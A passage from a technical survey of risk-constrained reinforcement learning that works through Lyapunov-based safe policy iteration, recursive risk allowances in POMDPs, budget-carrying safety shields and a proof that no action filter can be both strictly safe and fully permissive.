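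Neither level exceeds θ, so if the policy and the allowed sets converge, every allowed action has a risk of at most θ under the final policy, as does every state in which the agent takes such an action. The paper presents the method as stable in the two-state example but does not prove that it converges in general. It reports that the resulting policies are less conservative than those from either the stable operator or recursive constraints, and that they respond more consistently to θ than those from recursive constraints.

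The rule also works with Q-learning. The agent learns a third quantity, H(s,a), alongside the action values and risks. With linear function approximation, H varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and an action is allowed when H is above 0.5. Each update moves H towards 1 if the action passes its current test and towards 0 if it fails, so one bad risk estimate does not usually change an action's status.

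*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* tests this version on a variant of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The variant adds random noise to the car's speed and a cliff beyond the right-hand edge. The car's top speed is 0.07, and it falls off if it reaches the edge faster than 0.035. Each step carries a penalty of 1, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. The threshold is 0.3. The agent trains for a million episodes and represents each state with 4,096 features, of which 64 are active at a time. At the initial learning rate of 0.0025, an action that starts with H = 0 becomes allowed after passing four updates in the same state. By the end of training, when the rate is a tenth as large, it must pass 43. The paper concludes that adaptive hysteresis works well with both dynamic programming and reinforcement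 learning, and can be adapted to function approximation.

### Lyapunov functions

The comparison lemma uses the old policy's risk as an upper bound on the new policy's risk. The same proof works with a higher bound, provided its expected value never rises from one step to the next. Control theorists call such a bound a Lyapunov function, and the traditional example is the energy of a physical system as it comes to rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) used Lyapunov functions to restrict a learning controller and prove that it would bring a system to a target state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) used them to limit an expected total cost.

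If entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's work, the probability of failure is the expected total cost. For episodes that continue after a failure, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a bit to the state that records whether the agent has already failed, so that only the first entry counts. The bit is unnecessary here because failure ends the episode.

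In this setting, a Lyapunov function L gives every state a number that is at least 0. It is 1 in unsafe states, 0 in other terminal states and at most θ in the start state s0. The agent starts with a baseline policy that already meets the limit, and L must satisfy the following condition for it. In every state s,

Σ π(a | s) Σ T(s' | s, a) L(s') ≤ L(s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes a in s. The planner may then replace the baseline's choices in each state with any others that satisfy the same inequality.

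Every policy built in this way has P^π(s) ≤ L(s) in every state, so its risk from the start is at most θ. The proof is again by induction on n, using the risk of failure within n steps. This risk is at most L for n = 0, and averaging over the next states never takes it above L. Choosing L = P^π for the current policy gives the lemma's test, while a larger L allows the new policy to have a higher risk than the current one.

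The limit applies only at the start state s0. So if episodes in the two-state example start in s2 and θ = 0.85, the method can settle on "always L", even though that policy's risk in s1 exceeds the limit. Zhou and colleagues object that constraints on an expected total allow dangerous behaviour in rare states.

### Building the function with a linear program

To construct L, Chow and colleagues add an artificial cost ε(s) ≥ 0 to each non-terminal state. L(s) is the baseline's risk from s plus the expected total of these costs over the rest of the episode. Under the baseline, the expected value of L falls by ε(s) at each step, and the planner can use this difference to allow riskier actions.

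The artificial costs have to fit within the unused part of the limit. If n(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the baseline, the planner solves this linear program:

maximise Σ ε(s), subject to Σ n(s) ε(s) ≤ θ − P^π(s0)

A solution puts the whole amount of ε on the state that the baseline visits least, because a unit of ε uses up the least of the limit there. Chow and colleagues also give a simpler version with the same ε in every state, equal to the unused part of the limit divided by the expected length of the episode.

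The choice between the two makes a large difference in the two-state example. The agent starts in s1 with "always R" as the baseline and θ = 0.85, which leaves 0.262 of the limit unused. The baseline visits s1 1.96 times on average and s2 1.37 times, so the linear program sets ε to 0.191 in s2 and 0 in s1. But the agent has no choice of action in s2, so the allowance there has no effect. In s1, R uses all of L(s1) and no positive probability of taking L passes the test, so the planner keeps "always R" in every later round.

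With a constant ε, the planner can improve the policy. An episode lasts 3.33 moves on average, which gives ε = 0.0785, L(s1) = 0.85 and L(s2) = 0.674. Always taking L in s1 fails the test because 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.674 = 0.902. The corresponding figure for R is 0.771, so a mixture passes if it takes L with a probability of up to 0.601. This policy becomes the next baseline, and the process continues:

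| Round | Constant ε | Probability of L in s1 | Risk from s1 | Value from s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0 | 0.588 | −2.985 |
| 1 | 0.0785 | 0.601 | 0.797 | −2.024 |
| 2 | 0.0247 | 0.764 | 0.837 | −1.831 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 0.808 | 0.846 | −1.782 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.824 | 0.850 | −1.765 |

The risk approaches the limit from below and never exceeds it. If the agent may choose actions at random, the result is the best memoryless policy for this threshold. Lee and colleagues require deterministic policies, in which case L fails the first test and the planner keeps "always R".

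### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

The rounds in the table show safe policy iteration. Each round evaluates the current policy, constructs L from it, and picks the best action probabilities that pass the test in each state. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the limit, so does every later one, and that the expected reward never falls in any state. The current policy always passes its own test, so the planner can keep its old choices wherever it finds nothing better. Under the naive scheme, the current policy may contain actions that have just failed the test.

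The proof that the policies themselves converge needs small extra terms in both optimisation problems to break ties. In each round, safe value iteration rebuilds L after updating the action values by one step. Chow and colleagues prove that this method also stays within the limit and converges.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the best policy. The paper shows that some choice of artificial costs, possibly including negative ones, always makes L equal to the risk of an optimal policy. Computing these costs requires already knowing that policy, so Chow and colleagues replace them with an upper bound based on how far the baseline's action probabilities are from the optimal policy's. If this distance is small enough, the allowed policies include an optimal one, and dynamic programming finds it.

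The condition is very strict. When the highest cost per step is 1 and no episode lasts longer than T steps, the action probabilities in each state may differ from the baseline's by at most the unused part of the limit divided by 2T². Chow and colleagues use episodes of up to 200 steps and a cost limit of 5 in their standard grid world. Even if the baseline had no cost, leaving the whole limit unused, the permitted difference would be 5 / 80,000, or 1 in 16,000. If a deterministic policy chooses a different action from a deterministic baseline in a state, the difference there is 1. The theorem therefore has little bearing on their experiments. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify and that their practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality.

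### Results in the grid world

The experiments use a grid of 25 × 25 cells with obstacles between the start and the goal. Each move reduces the total reward by 1, and reaching the goal adds 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell. It incurs a constraint cost of 1 each time it is on an obstacle, and the expected total of these costs may be at most 5.

This limits the expected number of collisions, not the probability of having any. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the expected number of visits to a dangerous region is at least the probability of entering it. A limit of 0.1 would therefore also cap the probability of a collision at 0.1, but limits of 1 or more, such as those in the experiments, do not restrict it.

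With a known model, Chow and colleagues compared their methods with several others while the share of cells with obstacles rose from 0 to 0.5. Every method started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost. The results, averaged over 20 trials, were as follows:

| Method | Met the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | at all densities | good throughout |
| Safe value iteration | at all densities | near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
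| Penalty on constraint cost, with an adjusted weight | not at high densities | near-optimal in most settings |
| Stricter substitute constraints | at all densities | little better than the starting policy |

One of the substitute constraints divides the limit equally among the steps. With a limit of 5 and up to 200 steps, each step may have an expected cost of at most 0.025. This is safe, but stricter than necessary for an agent that reaches the goal in 50 steps, which could incur four times as much cost per step and stay within the limit. The other substitute first finds the choices that minimise an upper bound on the cost, then maximises reward among them. These choices stay fixed, whereas safe policy iteration recomputes the allowed choices as the policy improves. A single large linear program can find the exact optimum for a known model, but its computing time grows much faster with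 the number of states.

In a second experiment, the agents had no access to the model and used neural networks to estimate rewards, constraint costs and the remaining length of the episode. They received either their position or an image of the grid as input. The limit was 1 or 5, and training began with a random policy that might not meet it. Once the Lyapunov-based agents had found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe, and their rewards sometimes came close to those of unconstrained agents. The agents trained with a penalty often got lower rewards and exceeded the limit more often during training.

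### What later work has kept and replaced

Chow and colleagues said the next step was to use policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. The aim was still for every policy produced during training to be safe, including the final one.

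*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that the 2018 algorithms guarantee safety during training only if the first policy already meets the constraints. A planner with a known model can compute the safest policy and start there, but an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities may fail many times before it finds a safe policy to start from.

Lyapunov functions are also still used in their older role in control. *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to make learned controllers more stable. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the Lyapunov function built for one start state with a separate comparison in every state, because it requires deterministic policies that do well from all states. That function and the separate comparisons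 both give each state a single risk allowance, regardless of how much risk the agent took to get there. A risk budget that the agent carries from step to step removes this restriction.

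## Carrying a risk budget from step to step

How much risk an agent may take in a state depends on the rest of its plan, including the parts it never carries out. A limit on the risk from the start state applies to an average over everything that might happen, so a plan can be very dangerous in one case if it is safe enough in the others. Dynamic programming cannot handle such a limit directly. It finds the best choice for each state separately, which works only if the best plan from a state does not depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. Computer scientists call this property optimal substructure.

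### Danger in one branch, safety in another

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a rover in a cave. The rover can take tunnel A, which earns more reward, or tunnel B. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage. The expected damage must not exceed 5 units. The rover cannot see the terrain directly, which makes this a partially observable MDP. It therefore plans with a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state, and updates the belief after every observation.

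The rover's sensor reports whether tunnel A is rocky and is right 80% of the time. Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of no rocks. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that takes tunnel A regardless has an expected cost of exactly 5 at the start. In a simplified version of the problem, this plan earns 12 on average. Heading for tunnel B from the outset earns 10, and any plan that switches to B after a report earns less than 12. The best plan is therefore to enter tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although tunnel B would keep the expected cost within the limit at that point.

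Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. The plan correctly solves the problem as stated, so the algorithm is not at fault. But a planner that considers only the situation after a report of rocks cannot find this plan. A cost of 8 there is acceptable only because the cost after the other report is 2. If the cost after the other report were 3, the average would be 5.5 and the plan would break the limit.

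Replanning makes the outcome worse. A rover that applies the limit of 5 again after a report of rocks switches to tunnel B. On average, it then earns less than the 10 it would have earned by heading there from the start.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an even smaller example, with a single decision. An agent on the left can stay, which has no effect, or move right, which adds 1 to its reward and subtracts 1 from a second score. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 on both. The expected second score must not fall below 0. If the agent always starts on the left, it must never move. If it starts there with probability 0.75, it may move at most a third of the time, because the gains from starting on the right offset the losses from moving. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same example to show that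 the optimal policy depends on where the agent is likely to start.

### Applying the limit after every history

Ho and colleagues change the problem so that good luck in one branch can no longer pay for danger in another. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. After every history h that the policy can produce, they require

W(h) + V_C(b) ≤ c

where W(h) is the expected cost of the actions taken so far, V_C(b) is the expected cost still to come from the current belief b, and c is the original limit. The difference c − W(h) is the agent's remaining allowance. It starts at c and falls by the expected cost of each action. If the problem discounts costs by γ, the planner also divides the remainder by γ at each step.

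In the cave, the rover has incurred no cost when the report arrives, so its allowance is still 5. Entering tunnel A after a report of rocks would incur a cost of 8, which rules out that plan. The best remaining plan is to head for tunnel B from the outset and earn 10.

With the new constraint, the agent no longer needs randomness. Suppose an optimal policy picks at random between two actions after some history. A history records the actions taken, so the two actions lead to different later histories, and the limit must hold after all of them. Each action must therefore be acceptable by itself, and the agent loses no reward by always taking the more rewarding one. This argument fails if the limit applies only at the start, because a safer action can then compensate for a riskier one.

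Dynamic programming also works again if the planner treats the belief and the allowance together as the state. Ho and colleagues prove that repeatedly improving a policy then converges to the optimal rewards, if the starting policy stays within the allowance wherever possible. For pairs of belief and allowance where this is impossible, the planner has to set the cost to infinity.

This starting condition keeps the planner from oscillating. In each round, the planner keeps the actions whose expected cost under the current policy is within the allowance, much as the naive scheme does. But it rejects any action that might lead to a hopeless pair, because that action has an infinite cost. It keeps every other action, because the current policy stays within the allowance at all the next pairs. The planner therefore keeps the same actions in every round, as in an ordinary MDP.

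These results are compatible with the proof that there may be no memoryless deterministic policy that is best from every state. In the chain of four steps, a rewarding but risky action fails with probability 0.1, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. An agent that starts at the first step should take the risky action there and the careful one at the second step, but an agent that starts at the second step should take the risky action there. A memoryless deterministic policy has to choose one action for the second step, so it cannot be best for both agents. A deterministic policy that also depends on the remaining allowance is best from both starting points if it takes the risky action when 0.1 is left and the careful one when nothing is left.

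Planning with more than the current state is an older idea. According to *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023), Chen and Blankenship found dynamic programming equations for deterministic policies that use the history, and Chen and Feinberg later turned them into a form of value iteration.

The allowance is too strict, however, when the limit is on the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) writes the total risk as an expected sum of one-step risks, each being the probability that the next state is unsafe. Subtracting the full one-step risk of every action from the allowance ignores the chance that the agent fails before it takes the later ones. For example, if the limit is 0.28 and each risky action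 has a failure probability of 0.1, three such actions have a total risk of 0.271, which is within the limit. But their one-step risks add up to 0.3, so the allowance permits only two.

Loops make this worse. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, each use of R takes 0.3 from the allowance. After two uses the agent has 0.25 left, and if it returns to s1, either action would exceed what remains. Since it can always return once more, no policy satisfies the constraint, even though always taking R has a total risk of only 0.588. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they limit expected costs and that some applications may need limits on probabilities instead.

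### A search algorithm and its results

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, searches a tree in which each node holds a belief and an allowance. Before the search, it computes a policy with the lowest possible expected cost, which the agent follows from any node where the tree ends. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

1. Extend the tree, half the time towards promising actions and half the time at random.
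2. Update the upper and lower bounds on reward and cost at the nodes it has visited.
3. Remove nodes from which no policy can stay within the allowance, and actions that are certainly worse than an acceptable alternative.

To show that a plan stays within the limit forever, ARCS calculates how long the low-cost policy is guaranteed to stay within the allowance at each leaf of the tree. With a discount factor of 0.95, an allowance of 5 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the policy is safe for at least five steps. It is safe forever if the allowance is at least 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, or if the policy has no cost. When ARCS stops, its plan meets the limit and is close to optimal, but in some problems it never stops.

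The tests compared ARCS with an existing algorithm that limits only the expected cost at the start. One version of this algorithm also replanned at every step. The problems included the counterexample, a larger cave, and constrained versions of two standard problems, Tiger and RockSample. A run counted as a violation if the allowance fell below zero, and ARCS had no violations.

| Problem | Limit at start: violations | Limit at start: reward | Replanned: violations | Replanned: reward | ARCS: reward |
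|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Larger cave | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The violation rates show that self-destruction is common under a limit at the start, and that replanning does not reliably prevent it. Avoiding it takes away almost none of the reward in RockSample (5,7) but more than a third in RockSample (7,8).

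Some of this loss comes from the search rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to have any effect, ARCS still earned only −1.4 in Tiger, while a planner without constraints earned 1.93. The optimal policy in Tiger keeps returning to a few beliefs, and ARCS has to plan for the same belief again whenever the allowance differs.

### Linear programming and the difficulty of avoiding randomness

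If the designer accepts a risk limit that applies only at the start, linear programming can find the best policy for a known model. The unknowns are x(s,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For each state, the expected number of visits must equal the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals. The total reward and risk are weighted sums of these unknowns, so the planner maximises the reward while keeping the risk within the limit.

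In the two-state example without discounting, the constraints for θ = 0.85 are

x(L) + x(R) = 1 + 0.21 x(L) + 0.49 x(R)

0.7 x(L) + 0.3 x(R) ≤ 0.85

The solution with the shortest episodes has x(L) = 1.1125 and x(R) = 0.2375, so the agent should take L with probability 1.1125 / 1.35 = 0.824 whenever it is in s1. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method approaches the same mixture. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) proved in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints* that, under some technical conditions, solving for x in this way gives an optimal memoryless policy if all rewards and costs are undiscounted, though the policy may have to choose at random.

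A single linear program isn't enough if the reward has a discount factor and the risk does not, because the two totals then count visits differently. In *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) solves a series of programs with discount factors such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, stopping when a solution's true, undiscounted probabilities meet the limits. The reward's discount factor also rises, so the designer cannot fix it in advance. Planning took 4 milliseconds for a 10 × 10 grid and 12 minutes for a 75 × 75 grid.

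Requiring a deterministic memoryless policy makes the problem much harder. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the connection with the classic puzzle of whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home. The towns become states and the roads become actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves home, and the discount factor is 1/2. If there are N towns, a deterministic policy has a value of exactly 1 / (1 − 0.5^N) only if it makes such a round trip. Two constraints can require the value to equal this number, so finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints solves the puzzle.

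The problem is still hard when the constraint is on reachability. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers the deterministic memoryless policies that are most likely to reach a target. Deciding whether one of them has a discounted cost below a given value is NP-complete. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, nevertheless found a practical way to search for deterministic policies by translating the problem into a mixed-integer program, a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers.

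Adding the constraint to the state avoids this search but creates more states. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) points out that an agent with limited resources faces an ordinary MDP if the state records which resources it has, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources. A limit on total risk adds only one number to the state.

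### A shield that lets the agent divide its budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this extra number in a shield that bounds the total risk. The agent carries a budget q, which is the highest probability of failure it may still incur, and starts with q = θ. Along with each action a, it proposes a new budget α(s') for every possible next state s'. The shield accepts the proposal if it meets two conditions:

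Σ T(s' | s, a) α(s') ≤ q

α(s') ≥ P_min(s') for every s'

The first condition keeps the expected budget from growing. The second ensures that the agent can stay within its budget whichever state it reaches. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so its share is always 1, and the agent divides the rest among the other states. The agent may also choose between two actions at random, as long as the average over both fits the budget.

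In the three-state chain of Heck and colleagues, the budget lets the shield account for earlier risks, which a rule based only on the current state cannot do. The limit is again 0.2. If the agent takes the risky action in s0, its budget q1 in s1 must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q1 ≤ 0.2, so q1 is at most 0.111. The risky action in s1 has a minimal risk of 0.19, which exceeds this budget. If the agent was careful in s0, its budget in s1 is still 0.2, so it can take the risky action there.

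The same induction as for Lyapunov functions shows that the total risk stays within θ, with the current budget q as the upper bound. An agent in an ordinary state has no risk within 0 steps. If the risk within n steps never exceeds the budget, the risk within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the new budgets, which is at most q. The bound therefore holds for every n and for the total risk. Since q = θ at the start, the total risk from there is at most θ.

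Unlike a Lyapunov function, the budget can differ between two visits to the same state. The proof doesn't require episodes to end, and it covers any choices that the shield accepts. The bound therefore applies from the first training episode, before the agent has learned anything. With θ = 0.05, an agent may still fail in about 50 out of 1,000 training episodes.

### Dividing the budget in the two-state example

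With θ = 0.85, the agent starts in s1 with a budget of 0.85. If it takes L, the share for X is 1, so the budget for s2 must satisfy

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × α(s2) ≤ 0.85

and can be at most 0.5. This covers the minimal risk of s2, which is 0.412. From s2, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.3, where it needs no budget, and otherwise returns to s1. It can therefore have up to 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 when it returns.

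Action L has a minimal risk of 0.824, so the agent can no longer take it with certainty. But it can still take L with some probability if it then always takes R. This probability, y, must satisfy

0.824 y + 0.588 (1 − y) ≤ 0.714

and is at most 0.536. After this choice, the budget on the next return to s1 is 0.588, which is exactly the minimal risk, and the agent has to take R from then on.

This turns out to be the best policy within the limit. The reward has a discount and the risk does not, so it pays to take risks early and be careful later. The table compares it with simpler policies:

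| Policy | Risk from s1 | Value from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always R | 0.588 | −2.985 |
| L once, then always R | 0.824 | −1.851 |
| L with probability 0.824 at every visit | 0.850 | −1.765 |
| L, then L with probability 0.536, then always R | 0.850 | −1.736 |

The last policy makes one random choice under one constraint, which also fits a general result. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, if the reward and the constraints have different discount factors below 1, some optimal policy eventually becomes memoryless and deterministic. Until then, the policy may depend on time and choose at random, but randomizing adds no more actions than there are constraints.

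An agent that starts in s2 with the same θ of 0.85 can set a larger budget of 1 when it first reaches s1, since 0.7 × 1 is below 0.85, and then always take L. The agent therefore needs to act differently in s1 depending on its budget, which a memoryless policy in the original MDP does not allow.

### Why the shield keeps the best safe policy

Any policy whose risk from the start is at most θ can pass the shield if the agent sets the budget of each next state to the policy's own risk from that point on. These risks average to the policy's current risk, so the expected budget does not grow, and none is below the minimal risk. The best policy the shield accepts is therefore as good as the best safe policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the agent can reach this optimum using only the current state and budget.

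The shield therefore also permits the behaviour that Ho and colleagues want to prevent. Suppose that θ = 0.5 and the agent is about to learn which of two equally likely situations it is in. It can assign a budget of 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other, and then take a risk of 0.8 in the first even if a safer action is available. Ho and colleagues' rule would set the budget at 0.5 in both. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the designer cares only about the overall failure rate or also about the risk in each situation.

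Other methods add the cost incurred so far to the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that their agent instead chooses how much risk it may take in each possible next state, which lets the shield keep the optimum.

### Errors in the minimal risk

In practice, the planner only has an approximation β(s) of the minimal risk. The shield requires β to be an upper bound that is at most ε too high and that does not rise in any state when the planner applies the minimal-risk equations once more. The agent then always has an acceptable action. In a state s with a budget of at least β(s), it can take the action with the lowest average β over the next states and give each next state s' a budget of β(s'). The average of these new budgets is at most β(s), so it stays within the current budget.

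Underestimating a state's minimal risk could leave the agent stuck. If the true minimal risk is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.06, the agent might arrive with a budget of 0.06, which no action can satisfy. An overestimate keeps the guarantee but can exclude some safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of reward shrinks to 0 as β approaches the minimal risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below θ. Without such a policy, even a tiny overestimate can prevent the planner from building the shield. This happens in the two-state example when θ equals the minimal risk of s1, because any overestimate there exceeds the starting budget.

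Interval iteration computes β by maintaining both a lower and an upper bound. The printed algorithm uses the highest probability of failure at this step, but the definitions and proofs use the lowest.

### Experiments with the budget shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm based on neural networks. A network needs a fixed set of options, but the acceptable choices change with the state and the budget, so they had the agent propose an ordered pair of actions. If the first fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent chooses between them at random, giving the first the highest probability the budget permits. If neither fits, the agent uses an average of the random mixtures of actions that fit the budget.

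They tested the method in six environments:

| Environment | States | Limit on risk | Longest episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge, versions 1 and 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

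In the colour bomb grids, the agent looks for a coloured zone while avoiding bombs. In the bridge grids, it must reach the far side without falling into lava. For Pac-Man, the planner's safety model excluded the coins, just as Jansen and colleagues excluded the dots from theirs.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the colour bomb and bridge grids, its average reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield in most environments, and much more slowly in the bridge grids because it had to discover the bridge or a path around the lava, while an agent that ignores safety can walk straight ahead.

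Two established methods for learning under constraints, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, seemed to learn the constraint but earned much less reward. Part of the shield's advantage comes from having all the transition probabilities relevant to safety, whereas the other methods had to learn the risks from experience.

The strict limits may also have hindered the other methods, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the tests with a looser limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in media streaming and the first colour bomb grid while staying roughly within the limit, but it did so much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO with a penalty did not converge in either. Neither method converged within a million steps in the bridge grids or the second colour bomb grid.

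The media streaming task is a weak test of how well the agent divides its risk budget. The agent fills a data buffer by choosing between a fast and a slow action, and it fails if it uses the fast action more than 20 times in 40 steps. Because it decides how often to use the fast action, it can avoid failure with certainty. The grids are a better test because each move has a probability of 0.04 or 0.1 of going in a random wrong direction.

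The safety guarantee depends on accurate transition probabilities. If the designer does not know them, the agent has to rely on estimates of either the risk itself, as in *ProSh* (2025), or the transition probabilities, as Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

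## Why no action filter can be both safe and fully permissive

The budget shield limits total risk and keeps the best safe policy, but it needs the agent to declare how it will divide its risk among the possible next states. Most agents only propose an action. Heck and colleagues proved that for every risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no filter for such agents can both keep the total risk within the threshold and leave all safe behaviour unchanged.

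### Two guarantees

In this framework, a choice is a probability distribution over the actions in the current state, so an agent can pick one action with certainty or randomize among several. A history lists the states so far, the choices the agent executed and the actions it drew from them. A shield is a function that takes a history and a proposed choice and returns the choice the agent executes. It can use the whole history and exact knowledge of the MDP.

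Adding a shield to a policy produces a new policy. The shield allows the original policy if it never changes any of its choices. Heck and colleagues define two guarantees, with the threshold applied at the start state:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent proposes, the resulting policy has a total risk of at most θ.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield allows every policy that has a total risk of at most θ.

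With zero tolerance, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both. The conflict appears only when the agent may take some risk.

### The five-state example

Heck and colleagues prove the conflict with an MDP of five states and a threshold of 0.5. From the start state s0, chance takes the agent to s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each. In both states it can take a careful action, which leads to the goal, or a reckless one, which is certain to fail. There are four deterministic policies:

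| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Total risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both guarantees and the agent proposes the last policy. The shield has to change the reckless choice in s1 or in s2, because otherwise the agent always fails. Suppose it changes the choice in s1. If the agent instead proposes the second policy, which is reckless in s1 and careful in s2, and reaches s1, the history and the proposed choice are the same as before, so the shield makes the same change. But this policy is within the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive, which is a contradiction. If the shield changes the choice in s2, the third policy leads to the same contradiction.

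More memory or computing power would not help the filter. The total risk depends on what the agent would do in both s1 and s2, but an agent that reaches s1 never shows what it would have done in s2.

The proof also works for other thresholds with adjusted probabilities. For θ = 0.1, let s0 lead to s1 and s2 with probability 0.05 each, to failure with probability 0.05, and to the goal otherwise. An agent then has a total risk of 0.1 if it is reckless in one of the two states and 0.15 if it is reckless in both.

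### Why zero tolerance is different

Heck and colleagues trace the problem to what they call mixing. A shield that allows a set of policies must also allow any policy whose every possible history could have come from some policy in the set. In the example, the policy that is reckless in both states is such a mixture, because any history through s1 could have come from the second policy and any history through s2 from the third.

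Mixing policies from the set is safe when the risk threshold is zero. If a mixture had a positive risk, one of its histories would end in an unsafe state. Some policy in the set could have produced the same history, and its risk would then also be positive. When the threshold is positive, two policies can each stay within it by taking risks in different branches, but their mixture takes both risks and can exceed the threshold.

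Risks that follow one another in the same history are easier to handle. In the three-state chain with θ = 0.2, where the agent may take the risky action in s0 or s1 but not in both, a shield only has to record what the agent did in s0. For deterministic policies, such a shield keeps the total risk within the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

Könighofer and colleagues object to this kind of rule because it blocks actions based on risks the agent has already survived, but a limit on total risk has to count those risks.

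The conflict returns in the chain if the agent may choose at random, since its own randomness creates branches. Suppose it takes the risky action in s0 with probability 0.5. One policy then takes the risky action in s1 only if the first action was risky, for a total risk of 0.186, and another does so only if the first action was careful, for a total risk of 0.19. Both policies are within the limit, but taking the risky action in s1 in both cases gives a total risk of 0.231, which is above the limit.

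### Why a declared budget avoids the problem

This result does not contradict the guarantees of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because their agent declares a budget for each possible next state. In the five-state example, the two budgets can add up to at most 1. An agent that will act recklessly in s1 has to assign a budget of 1 to s1 and 0 to s2 before the next state is drawn. The shield can then check a reckless action in s1 against the budget declared for that state. Both safe policies with a reckless action remain possible, but a policy that is reckless in both states does not, because it would need a budget of 1 for each.

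The impossibility proof requires the shield to receive the same input from two policies that differ only in the other branch. Declared budgets make the inputs different, so the proof does not apply. However, the agent has to learn how to set its budgets, so a designer cannot simply put this shield around an existing agent. The optimality guarantee covers the best policy the agent can learn, and does not ensure that a particular agent's behaviour passes through unchanged.

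A filter can instead keep track of the budget itself. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a method, which starts with a budget of θ. It allows an action if the action's minimal risk is within the budget, and otherwise substitutes the safest action. The budget in the next state s' is then

P_min(s') + (current budget − minimal risk of the executed action)

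The unused risk is thus the same in every possible next state. The expected new budget equals the current one, and the budget never falls below the minimal risk, so the safest action always fits within it. By the same induction as for the declared budgets, the total risk stays within θ.

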